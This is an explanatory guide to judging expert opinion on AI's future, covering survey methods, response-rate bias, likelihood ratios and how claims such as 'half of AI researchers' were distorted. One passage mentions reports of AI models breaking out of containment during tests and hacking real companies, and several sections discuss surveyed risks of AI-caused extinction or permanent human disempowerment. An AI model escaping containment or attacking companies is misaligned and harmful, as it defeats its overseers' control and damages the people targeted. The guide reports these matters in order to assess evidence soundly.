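# How to weigh expert opinion in AI forecasting: surveys, quotations and informal impressions

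## What counts as expert opinion on AI's future, and what it can show

Past cases can't show when machines will match people at every kind of work, or how likely their arrival is to end in disaster, so people who want to know where artificial intelligence (AI) is going ask those who build and study it. The answers reach the public through surveys, interviews, open letters, and remarks by well-known scientists or company staff, such as the laboratory employees who warned in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone. How much weight an answer deserves depends a good deal on how it was obtained.

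The sentence "many AI researchers think AI could be catastrophic" could be based on very different sources, and its wording doesn't show which. The writer may have read a survey of thousands of researchers, the forecasts of a standing panel, or a set of interviews. The writer may instead be relying on a letter signed by famous people, one scientist's remark on television, or something an unnamed employee told a reporter. Or the writer may simply have the impression, from conversations, that people in the field talk this way.

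News reports often mix several kinds of expert opinion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a resignation post, "surveys of AI researchers and safety experts", a remark by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, an assessment by more than 270 experts and an open letter. Hinton's remark and the assessment both give a figure of 10%, but for different outcomes. Hinton's 10% is the chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. The experts gave the same probability to a much smaller disaster, with more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards.

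### The record each kind of source leaves

In an expert survey, researchers ask a defined group the same written questions and report how many people they contacted and how many replied. A survey leaves the fullest record of any of these sources. Readers can look up who was eligible, the exact wording of the questions, the dates and the spread of answers.

A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which lets its organisers see whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of experts (computer scientists, economists, technologists) and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts whatever their field. *Experts and Superforecasters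 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute, compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026. The experts among them raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10, a rise that changes in the panel's membership cannot explain.

Interviews usually reach fewer people than surveys but can record their reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They report finding seven through a literature search, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier interviewees. Twenty of the 25 named the automation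 of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Reporting this as "80% of AI researchers" would be a misuse of the result, because it describes only the people interviewed. The paper includes its list of questions, so readers can see what the interviewees were responding to.

A signed letter provides a fixed text and a list of names. The best-known one, from 2023, calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The text contains no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign sincerely. Readers also can't tell from a list of signatories how many people saw the letter and declined to sign.

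A quotation records what one person said on one occasion. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives Hinton's remark at more length than most outlets. He told the BBC that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Retellings rarely include the second part. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in the same week the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Both men are on record and can be held to their words, but neither was speaking for the field.

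Informal impressions are weaker evidence still. They are claims about what experts think that rest on conversations or unnamed sources, with no record of who was asked or what they were asked. When a newspaper cites a person familiar with a company's thinking, the reporter knows who that is but readers don't. A writer who says that everyone he talks to is worried may not know how many people that was. Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, is another example. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. His post has some value as evidence because he had access that his readers lacked, but they cannot tell whether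 he was describing six colleagues or two hundred.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and some survey terms

Claims about what "AI researchers" think are most often based on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs it among people who have recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents answered the 2024 round in December, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The questions have stayed almost the same throughout and cover when AI will reach various milestones, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be.

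The most quoted milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. Respondents set aside tasks where being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and judge whether such machines are feasible, regardless of how quickly people adopt them. They also assume that science continues without major disruption.

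A median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order of size, and it can differ greatly from the mean, or average. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, while the median was 10%. A minority of very high answers raises the mean without changing the median. To get the familiar HLMI dates, such as 2047 from the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. People reasonably call that year "the median forecast", but it may not be the year the middle respondent would have named.

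The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answered it. In 2024, 2,052 answers came back from 19,874 invitations, or about 10%. A low rate is a reason to look for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who do not. Suppose a field has 1,000 members, of whom 100 are alarmed about AI. If 30% of the alarmed members and 10% of the others answer a survey, it receives 30 alarmed replies and 90 calm ones, so 25% of respondents are alarmed, compared with 10% of the field. If both groups had answered at 12%, the response rate would have been the same and the result would have been right, so the response rate alone cannot show whether the bias exists. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the survey's methods, distinguishes two sources of this bias: some people never take part (unit non-response), and others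 take part but skip questions or drop out (item non-response).

### From report to belief, and from belief to outcome

If a survey had no such faults and every researcher in the field answered it honestly, a reader would know what the field believes, but not yet whether AI will be catastrophic. Inferring what experts believe from a report requires different evidence than inferring what will happen from what they believe.

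Grace and colleagues, who run the ESPAI, describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape the technology. A large survey with a published method can therefore be strong evidence of what AI researchers believe but rather weak evidence of what will happen. A single forecaster with an excellent record on similar questions may be a better guide to what will happen, even though that person's forecast is almost no evidence of what AI researchers think.

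Arguments that cite expert opinion differ in how much they depend on the experts' ability to predict. AI Impacts offers two reasons for wanting researchers' guesses even when they are "probably not a reliable forecast". The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A sound survey can refute this even if no respondent is good at prediction, because the claim is only about what researchers believe. The *FAQ* also concludes that the old assumption of confident safety was mistaken. That conclusion requires a modest inference from belief to outcome, namely that worry among informed people is a reason to investigate. The second reason is that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. This argument relies more on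 the experts' judgement, since it holds only if knowing about AI research helps at least somewhat in foreseeing its effects.

### How strong a piece of evidence is

The likelihood ratio measures how far a report should move someone's belief in a claim. It is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false (or if some stated rival is true). A ratio near 1 means the report was about as likely either way, so it is nearly worthless as evidence.

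Suppose somebody draws ten experts at random from a large field, asks each whether AI's future alarms them, and finds that five say yes. There are 252 ways to pick which five of the ten are alarmed. If the alarmed share of the field is p, the probability of exactly five is

252 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁵.

If half the field is alarmed, this probability is 0.246. If only 5% is alarmed, it is about 0.00006. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4,000. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who initially thought the 5% figure a thousand times more likely than the 50% figure should now favor 50% by about four to one.

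Even a sample of ten is enough here because the two hypotheses, 5% and 50%, are far apart. If we replace 5% with 30%, the probability of five alarmed experts rises to 0.103, and the ratio is only 2.4. Ten random answers can therefore be strong evidence against the idea that alarm is a fringe view, but still be nearly useless for telling whether a third of the field is alarmed or half of it.

The arithmetic also holds only if the experts are chosen at random. In a field of 20,000, a reporter who looks for five alarmed experts will find them whether 5% of the field is alarmed or half of it is, since even 5% is 1,000 people. The five quotations therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes them almost no evidence of how widespread alarm is, however eminent the people quoted.

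All of this concerns what experts believe. To infer from it how likely a catastrophe is, one would need to know how much more probable it is that half the field would be alarmed if a catastrophe were coming than if none were. No sample of experts, however large, can supply that ratio. Estimating it would take a history of similar alarms, some borne out and some not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists a lack of "resolved forecasts for calibration" among the field's weaknesses, meaning that too few predictions have come due for anyone to compare the probabilities with events. Readers therefore have to judge for themselves how readily researchers would have become alarmed about a technology that was going to turn out fine.

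### Why testimony counts at all, and the novice's problem

The standard text on why an expert's say-so should count as evidence is *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001). Some philosophers he discusses hold that a bare assertion gives a listener some reason to believe it, unless stronger reasons tell against it. Another, John Hardwig, calls a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily blind. Goldman doesn't settle what ultimately justifies believing what others say, but he argues that what a listener learns about the speaker can strengthen or destroy the case for believing him. If a passer-by states an advanced theorem, a listener has more reason to believe him if he is a mathematics professor than if he is nine years old. If a man calls out the make and color of passing cars while your eyes are shut, you have some reason to believe him, but you lose it if you open your eyes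 and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

Expert testimony is evidence to the extent that the expert is in a position to know. Goldman defines an expert, in the strong sense, as someone who has many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to answer new questions in it correctly. An expert in his weaker sense knows the existing evidence and the state of the debate but may be wrong on the main questions. AI researchers are strong experts on how present systems work, but no one can currently show more than weak expertise on what AI will do to the world by 2050.

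Goldman's main problem is that of a novice who faces two experts who disagree and cannot judge the matter himself. *Experts* examines five kinds of evidence that such a person might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how each copes with the other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties say of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
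- their past track records

None of these is easy to use. Much of an expert's argument consists of statements that the novice cannot check. He can notice that one side always has a rebuttal and the other never does. Goldman counts this as a fair but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, though a practised debater can give a similar impression. The novice could instead try to settle the question himself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, calls this extremely unpromising, since the experts are assumed to have a significant edge from their training.

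A survey supplies the second item on the list, and Goldman is wary of that kind of evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. In the terms used above, each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Similarly, hearing a rumor from a fourth person does not make it more likely to be true if all four heard it from the same source.

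Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. The principle looks too strong in at least one kind of case, where a follower chose a guru after checking the guru's record. That follower has contributed a judgement of his own, even if he has copied everything since. Most researchers who take their view of AI risk from a respected colleague probably fall somewhere between him and a follower who defers blindly. A survey is right to count each of them as holding the view, but a thousand of them may be much weaker evidence about what AI will do than a thousand independent judgements, and the survey total does not show how much weaker.

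## Trace the claim to who was asked what, and when

Writers usually shorten a finding about expert opinion each time they repeat it. To recover what was left out, a reader can go past press accounts, even good ones, to the original report by the people who asked the questions. An article's links often lead there in two or three steps. If they don't, a search for the reported number together with a distinctive phrase usually will.

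Six facts from that report are worth writing down before rereading the claim:

- the population, meaning who was eligible to take part
- how many people the organisers contacted
- how many answered this particular question, which can be far fewer than took the survey
- the exact wording, with any conditions and time limits
- when people answered, which may be long before the results came out
- the statistic, which may be a median, a mean, or the share of people above some threshold

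A reader can then compare the claim with the record word by word. Most distortions are small substitutions, such as "extinction" for "extinction or something comparably bad", or "AI researchers" for authors at two conferences.

### How "half of AI researchers" came about

In 2023 the claim that half of AI researchers think there is a 10% chance that AI kills us spread through talks, opinion pieces and news sites. It comes from the 2022 round of the ESPAI. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the survey's population was researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The organisers divided these researchers at random between their own survey and another team's, then emailed everyone assigned to their own survey whose address they could find, about 4,271 people. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022 they received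 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

Three questions in that survey could be the source of the claim. The outcome question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question asked about the same outcome from a narrower cause, human inability to control future advanced AI systems. AI Impacts reports the medians. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check by Sundin (2023), gives the number of answers to each question, and other readers of the survey give the same counts for the extinction and control questions.

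| Question (2022) | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, share given to "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% |
| Extinction question | 149 | 5% |
| Control question | 162 | 10% |

Of those who answered the outcome question, 48% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, while another 25% gave it 0%. The best-known version of the claim seems to come from a different question. In their talk "The AI Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology say that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI", according to the transcript at The Singju Post. That is the control question, where a median of 10% means that about half of the 162 answers were 10% or higher. But when the broadcaster Lester Holt interviewed the two men, he closely paraphrased the outcome result, saying that "nearly half"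 saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction", as the transcript in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences, tech experts warn* shows. The two findings have therefore circulated as one, and the 48% is the wrong figure for checking the claim in the talk.

The talk had already left out the "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" that the control question covers, and Center for Humane Technology listed the same shortened sentence among the talk's major takeaways. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Sundin quotes from *Time*, also dropped the reference to control when he wrote that, in the view of half the field's researchers, the chance of AI "causing human extinction" is 10% or more. The headline of BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* dropped the 10% too, leaving a claim that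 someone who puts the probability at one in a million could accept. The article itself quotes Harris's sentence in full.

The description of the respondents changed too. Harris and Raskin compared the result to half of a plane's engineers giving it a 10% chance of going down. The respondents had written conference papers from across machine learning, and the survey doesn't show how many of them had worked on the systems discussed in the talk. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book arguing that superintelligence would be fatal, keeps the 48% and the phrase "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" but describes the 738 respondents as conference "attendees". This is a minor error, but it is easier to attend a conference than to have a paper accepted there.

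The 48% figure also predates a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts repeated the outcome question. That time, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, according to a passage from the later paper quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. AI Impacts had widened the pool from two publication venues to six, so the drop doesn't prove that researchers had become less worried. But once the 2023 results were out, anyone citing "half" was using the higher of two available figures.

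The same IFLScience article calls the 2023 median of 5% a "mean", and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) calls it an "average estimate". In the 2022 outcome question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%, so confusing the two can make the average answer look much lower than it was. Both errors make researchers sound less worried, which shows that misreporting doesn't always exaggerate alarm. A writer's opinion of the survey also doesn't predict how accurately they paraphrase it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is hostile to the 2023 survey but keeps both "extinction" and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

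### Did only 162 people answer?

Sundin mainly objects that the famous sentence rests on 162 people. He divides 162 by the 4,271 invited to get a response rate of 4%, and concludes that the result can't support any far-reaching claim. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* goes further and calls the sentence false.

The count of 162 is right, but the 4% is misleading. AI Impacts put the extinction and control questions to random subsets of respondents, so most of the 4,271 never had a chance to answer the control question. A question shown to half the respondents will get about half as many answers even if nobody refuses it. Because chance decided who saw the control question, the people who answered it should resemble the other respondents, but the smaller sample makes the result less precise. If about half of 162 randomly chosen respondents give at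 least 10%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points for the 559 answers to the outcome question.

AI Impacts makes the same reply in its *FAQ*, adding that 97% and 95% of respondents answered some version of the two types of question that mention extinction. But those percentages are for 2023, and Sundin was writing about 2022. In the 2022 round, 149 and 162 answers make 311, or 42% of the 738 respondents. The outcome question has 559 answers, or 76%. The *FAQ* says that the other rounds were very similar to 2023. That is true of the random assignment of questions, but "nearly everyone answered" is not true of the 2022 survey, which produced the famous sentence.

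About 268 of the 559 people who answered the outcome question (48%) gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. If none of the 179 respondents without an answer would have done so, the share among the full 738 would be 36%. If all of them would have, it would be 61%. Both extremes are very unlikely, and some of the 179 may never have reached the question. Missing answers could matter far less for the 2023 results. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the extinction questions.

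The critics are right about the number of respondents. Sundin quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as writing in the *New York Times* of "over 700 top academics", and Techdirt finds the same figure in the talk. No more than 559 people answered any of the three questions, and only 162 answered the one whose wording the talk uses. Sundin is also right that Harris and Raskin chose the question with the higher median. Had they used the extinction question, they would have said that half of researchers see a 5% or greater chance. Oddly, the control question drew the higher number, though it describes only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts attributes this to noise or to people finding a specific story more plausible than a general one, and either explanation is a reason not to rely on the 10% alone.

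Sundin shows that the same data could easily yield the opposite headline. In the outcome question, 110 people (20%) gave "extremely good" a probability of 50% or more, while 50 people (9%) did so for "extremely bad". Someone could have reported that one in five AI researchers thinks an extremely good outcome is at least as likely as not.

His title nevertheless denies too much. A low response rate doesn't show that a claim is false, nor does it settle whether the 17% who took part resemble the field. The record does support saying that in mid-2022, 48% of the 559 machine-learning authors who answered gave at least a 10% chance that HLMI, once it exists, will have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example.

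### "Kills us all": a restatement from November 2026

In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appeared on TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. MIRI holds that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Scher gave the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if "we keep building it".

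He names the organisation that ran the survey and calls the figure a median, which makes this claim far easier to trace than most. He doesn't say which round he means, but the 2024 round fits best, since its results had come out two months earlier and its median was 10%. The median in earlier rounds was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

The main difference between Scher's claim and the survey question is the event. Respondents gave one probability for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, but "kills us all" describes only extinction. A researcher who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines would have included that outcome. Someone who answered 10% might put extinction alone at 9% or 1%, and we can't tell which. Disempowerment on that scale would also be a disaster, so the finding is alarming either way. But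 respondents weren't asked in this question for the probability of extinction alone, and the median researcher's figure for that is unlikely to be higher than the number Scher gave.

"If we keep building it" is also Scher's addition. The 2022 wording refers to "future AI advances" without assuming that development continues, so a respondent who thought governments might halt the technology could have given a lower answer. Omitting disempowerment has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one.

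The researchers answered in December 2024, almost two years before the broadcast. The programme discussed recent reports of models breaking out of containment during tests and hacking real companies, which the respondents could not have taken into account. They may or may not be more worried now, but a listener who heard "the median view is" would reasonably take it for a current opinion.

### A forecast about votes, reported as a probability

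In those two cases the organisers described their own results correctly, but people who repeated the results got them wrong. LEAP shows that an original source can also misreport its respondents' answers.

The first release of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, dated 10 November 2025, drew on a panel of 339 experts. One of its headline findings was that these experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. As support, it cited the average expert's forecast of a 23% chance that the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario by 2030, and 28% for a "slow" one.

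Yarrow Bouchard quotes the wording from the appendix in a 14 November addition to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Respondents had to say "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for progress, so they were forecasting how a future vote would divide. On 20 November Bouchard added the objection that you can't derive a probability from such a forecast. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think she is 90% likely to win the election.

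The size of the discrepancy depends on how reliable the respondent thinks the panel is. A worked example by titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, can be adapted to vote shares. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has probability p. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress is not. Her expected vote share is

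0.9p + 0.2(1 − p).

If p is 23%, this comes to 36%. The panel scored forecasts by squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer, so she should have answered 36% rather than 23%. An expert with the same view of the panel who did answer 23% would have a p of only about 4%. If she thought that just 10% of panellists would wrongly choose "rapid", her p would be 16%. The reported number equals her own probability only in special cases, such as when she expects every panellist to judge correctly.

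Few respondents probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, including the scenario descriptions, and titotal reports that one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as though it were about the probability of rapid progress. Others probably did the same. If so, the answers are a mix of probabilities and vote shares that can't be separated.

By 2 December the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The correction is right and came quickly. The description now matches the question, but this doesn't show which question people had in mind when they answered.

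The institute asked indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas anyone can count panellists' votes. One of the report's authors also defended reading the results as the probability that a scenario best matches reality, arguing that the panel's collective judgement stands in for the truth. That reading works if respondents expect the panel to be nearly unanimous and correct, which seems a lot to assume about a question with three loosely defined answers. The better remedy, proposed by titotal, is to ask for the expert's own probability and add a separate question about the panel that can be scored. The error affects one of 18 questions, and Ezra Karger of the institute pointed out that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's main findings. Still, the question was one of the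 few about AI progress in general, so people were always likely to quote it.

Copies of the first release containing the words "23% chance" are still online. Someone who traces the claim to the original report and stops there will confirm a mistake that its authors have withdrawn, so it is worth checking whether the first source has a later version.

### When the trail ends in "researchers say"

Often no original source can be found. An article says that researchers believe something and links to a second article, which says the same without a link. The claim may still be true, since the writer may know the field well, but the reader should treat it as an informal impression, meaning that at least one person, presumably a researcher, said something like this to somebody. Citing a survey that the writer might have had in mind makes the claim look better supported than it is if the survey's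 wording doesn't match. Anyone who repeats the claim can write "an article reports, without naming anyone, that researchers believe" and leave out any suggestion of how many.

News agencies have faced this problem for longer than AI forecasters have, and they publish rules for it. The Associated Press's statement of news values (AP, 2024) allows material from an anonymous source only if it is information, "not opinion or speculation", that is vital to the report, if it is available only on the source's terms of anonymity, and if the source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the agency routinely wants more than one independent source, and that reporters should describe an unnamed source as specifically as they can.

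The Reuters *Handbook of Journalism* (2008) calls anonymous sources the weakest and tells journalists never to "cite sources in the plural when we have only one". It requires any opinion they quote to be authoritative and come from a named source. In its example, an unnamed person who expects a company's shares to rise 20% may own some, and readers can allow for that only if they know who is speaking.

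The claim "Experts believe that AI could kill everyone", with no names and no survey, does badly under these rules. As a forecast, it is opinion or speculation, which neither AP nor Reuters accepts from unnamed sources. As a report on the state of opinion, it is information of a kind, but it needs a source with direct knowledge. A researcher knows her own view and what colleagues have told her, but she can't know what thousands of strangers think unless somebody has surveyed them. Anonymity is also hard to justify, because many researchers state their views on AI risk under their own names. AP bans citing unnamed "analysts" for views that are widespread and easy to obtain elsewhere, and sentences about AI usually use "experts" in the same way.

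Under AP's rules, a reporter could use an unnamed employee's account of an internal safety test result, with a second source and an editor's approval. The account is information rather than opinion, the employee may have seen the result, and there may be no other way to learn it.

Surveys don't break the same rules, even though readers can't match the opinions to names. A survey report makes a factual claim about how many people gave a particular answer, and a named organisation is responsible for that claim. AI Impacts thanks several hundred participants by name in its 2022 report, but the dataset it published is anonymous. Critics could still recount the answers because AI Impacts had published them, and Bouchard could catch LEAP's error because the exact question was in the appendix.

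## Judge whether the people who answered represent the field

A survey's figures can be correct and still describe only the people who replied. A writer who reports the answers of the 1,580 respondents to the 2024 ESPAI as the views of "AI researchers" assumes that the rest of the field would have answered similarly. That may be wrong if the organisers didn't invite some part of the field, or if non-response bias affected the results.

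### How the ESPAI finds its respondents

AI Impacts invites researchers who published in the relevant year at any venue on its list. Since 2023 the list has had six entries: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Most are conferences because most machine-learning research appears there rather than in journals. AI Impacts writes individually to every eligible researcher whose contact details it can find. It doesn't pick experts by reputation or ask respondents to pass the survey on. A link shared among colleagues tends to reach people who already care about the subject.

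Authors receive an advance notice, an invitation and then repeated reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts pays participants about $50 each for roughly 15 minutes' work. Roughly half the respondents in 2022 seem to have needed reminders, since the response rate was 8–9% at first and about 17% after several reminders.

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers and heard back from 2,778, a response rate of 15% by its own count. The rate fell to 10% in the December 2024 round. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts analysed only 1,580 of that round's 2,052 responses, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

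Dividing 1,580 by the 19,874 addresses gives 8%, which is too low because the list presumably also included people who were invited by mistake and never replied. They should also be excluded from the total. If people invited by mistake replied about as often as everyone else, the response rate among eligible researchers was still 10%.

### What a low response rate can tell a reader

Critics compare these rates with the 60% or more that some medical journals require before publishing a survey. AI Impacts replies that its rates are normal for a survey of this kind. It cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. Specialised groups such as scientists also tended to respond less often. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, similar in size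 and recruitment, had a response rate of 4%.

This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts ran its survey badly. It doesn't answer the charge of bias, since a typical response rate can go with a badly skewed sample. Suppose a share R of the people invited reply, and we want to know what proportion of all those invited are concerned about AI. The survey's error is

(1 − R) × (concerned share of respondents − concerned share of non-respondents).

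A survey with a lower response rate can be more accurate if its respondents differ less from the people who didn't reply. If 60% reply and the two groups differ by 30 percentage points, the error is 12 points. If only 10% reply but the groups differ by 10 points, the error is 9 points. A low response rate is still a weakness, because nearly all of any difference between the groups becomes error in the result.

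Researchers can learn how large the difference usually is only from cases where they know something about the people who didn't answer, for instance from official records. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva pooled 59 such studies in 2008 and found that the response rate alone was a poor predictor of bias, which varied a great deal between questions within the same survey. The ESPAI sample could therefore be fine for estimating when AI will fold laundry but skewed on extinction, so it matters whether views on catastrophe, in particular, affected who replied.

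### Were worried researchers more likely to answer?

One researcher who had ignored the invitation told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted people who get less email and people "keen to have their voices heard", and therefore more junior researchers. Her reason for not replying would bias the results only if busy people think differently about AI. The wish to be heard is more likely to bias them, because a researcher who fears a catastrophe has an obvious motive to say so.

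AI Impacts relies partly on a vague invitation to limit self-selection. People who don't know that a survey covers extinction can't accept or refuse it for that reason. But the invitation links to earlier rounds and names the organisers, whom some recipients associate with AI safety. In 2022 AI Impacts tried different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though it says this was not a careful experiment. Equal response rates would be weak evidence in any case, because a MIRI logo might attract some worried researchers and put off as many unworried ones, changing the results but not the response rate. Comparing the answers received under each logo would be a better test.

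People's behavior after opening the survey is more informative. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction. Among people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts argues that few researchers probably refused the survey because they disliked its subject. Most could not have known the subject before opening the survey, so if many disliked it enough to refuse, a fair number should also have quit when they reached it. Payment weakens this argument somewhat, because people halfway through a paid survey have a reason to finish even if they find a question silly.

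AI Impacts also looked up the available details of many people who hadn't replied. Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, with a few exceptions. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about a tenth of the people invited were women, so their lower response rate can't have moved the results much. If the share of women who are concerned differed from the overall share by ten points, the shortfall would shift the total by about a third of a point. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the field look more worried.

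Checks of this kind can only cover public information about people. A researcher's website often lists the country where she studied, but usually not her opinion of AI risk. Two men of the same age in the same department may react completely differently to an email from AI Impacts.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" or "a little", which the survey explained as the subject having come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is the strongest evidence in AI Impacts' favor, because people who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm about it.

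At the other end of the scale, 10.3% of respondents said that the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if all the especially interested respondents were in that group, removing them from the survey would lower the range to between 31% and 45%, which is still a large minority.

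These results do little to rule out the possibility that some researchers stay away because they think questions about extinction are worthless or harmful. Their absence would make the sample look too worried, even if the respondents had given the matter little thought. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases. In 2024 it gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, and two of the 12 who used it cited the consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of nearly 20,000 are too few to show how common this is. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts that the number is so high. If it were that high, and if all of these people would have put the risk below 10%, the share of the 2024 sample putting it at 10% or more would fall from 51%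 to about 46%.

Nearly all this evidence is about 2023. In the next round, the response rate was a third lower, and the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers probably did become more worried, but some of the rise could be due to a change in who replied. For example, suppose 40% of a field is concerned in both years and the first survey measures this correctly. The second will show 51% if concerned people have become about 1.6 times as likely to reply as the others. The checks made in 2023 are therefore better evidence for the level of concern that year than for the change since.

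### Correcting for unequal response

A reader who suspects this kind of bias can work out how much it would matter. Let t be the true share of the field that is concerned, and suppose that concerned researchers are r times as likely to answer as the others. The replies will then contain concerned and unconcerned people in the ratio rt to (1 − t). If q is the concerned share of respondents,

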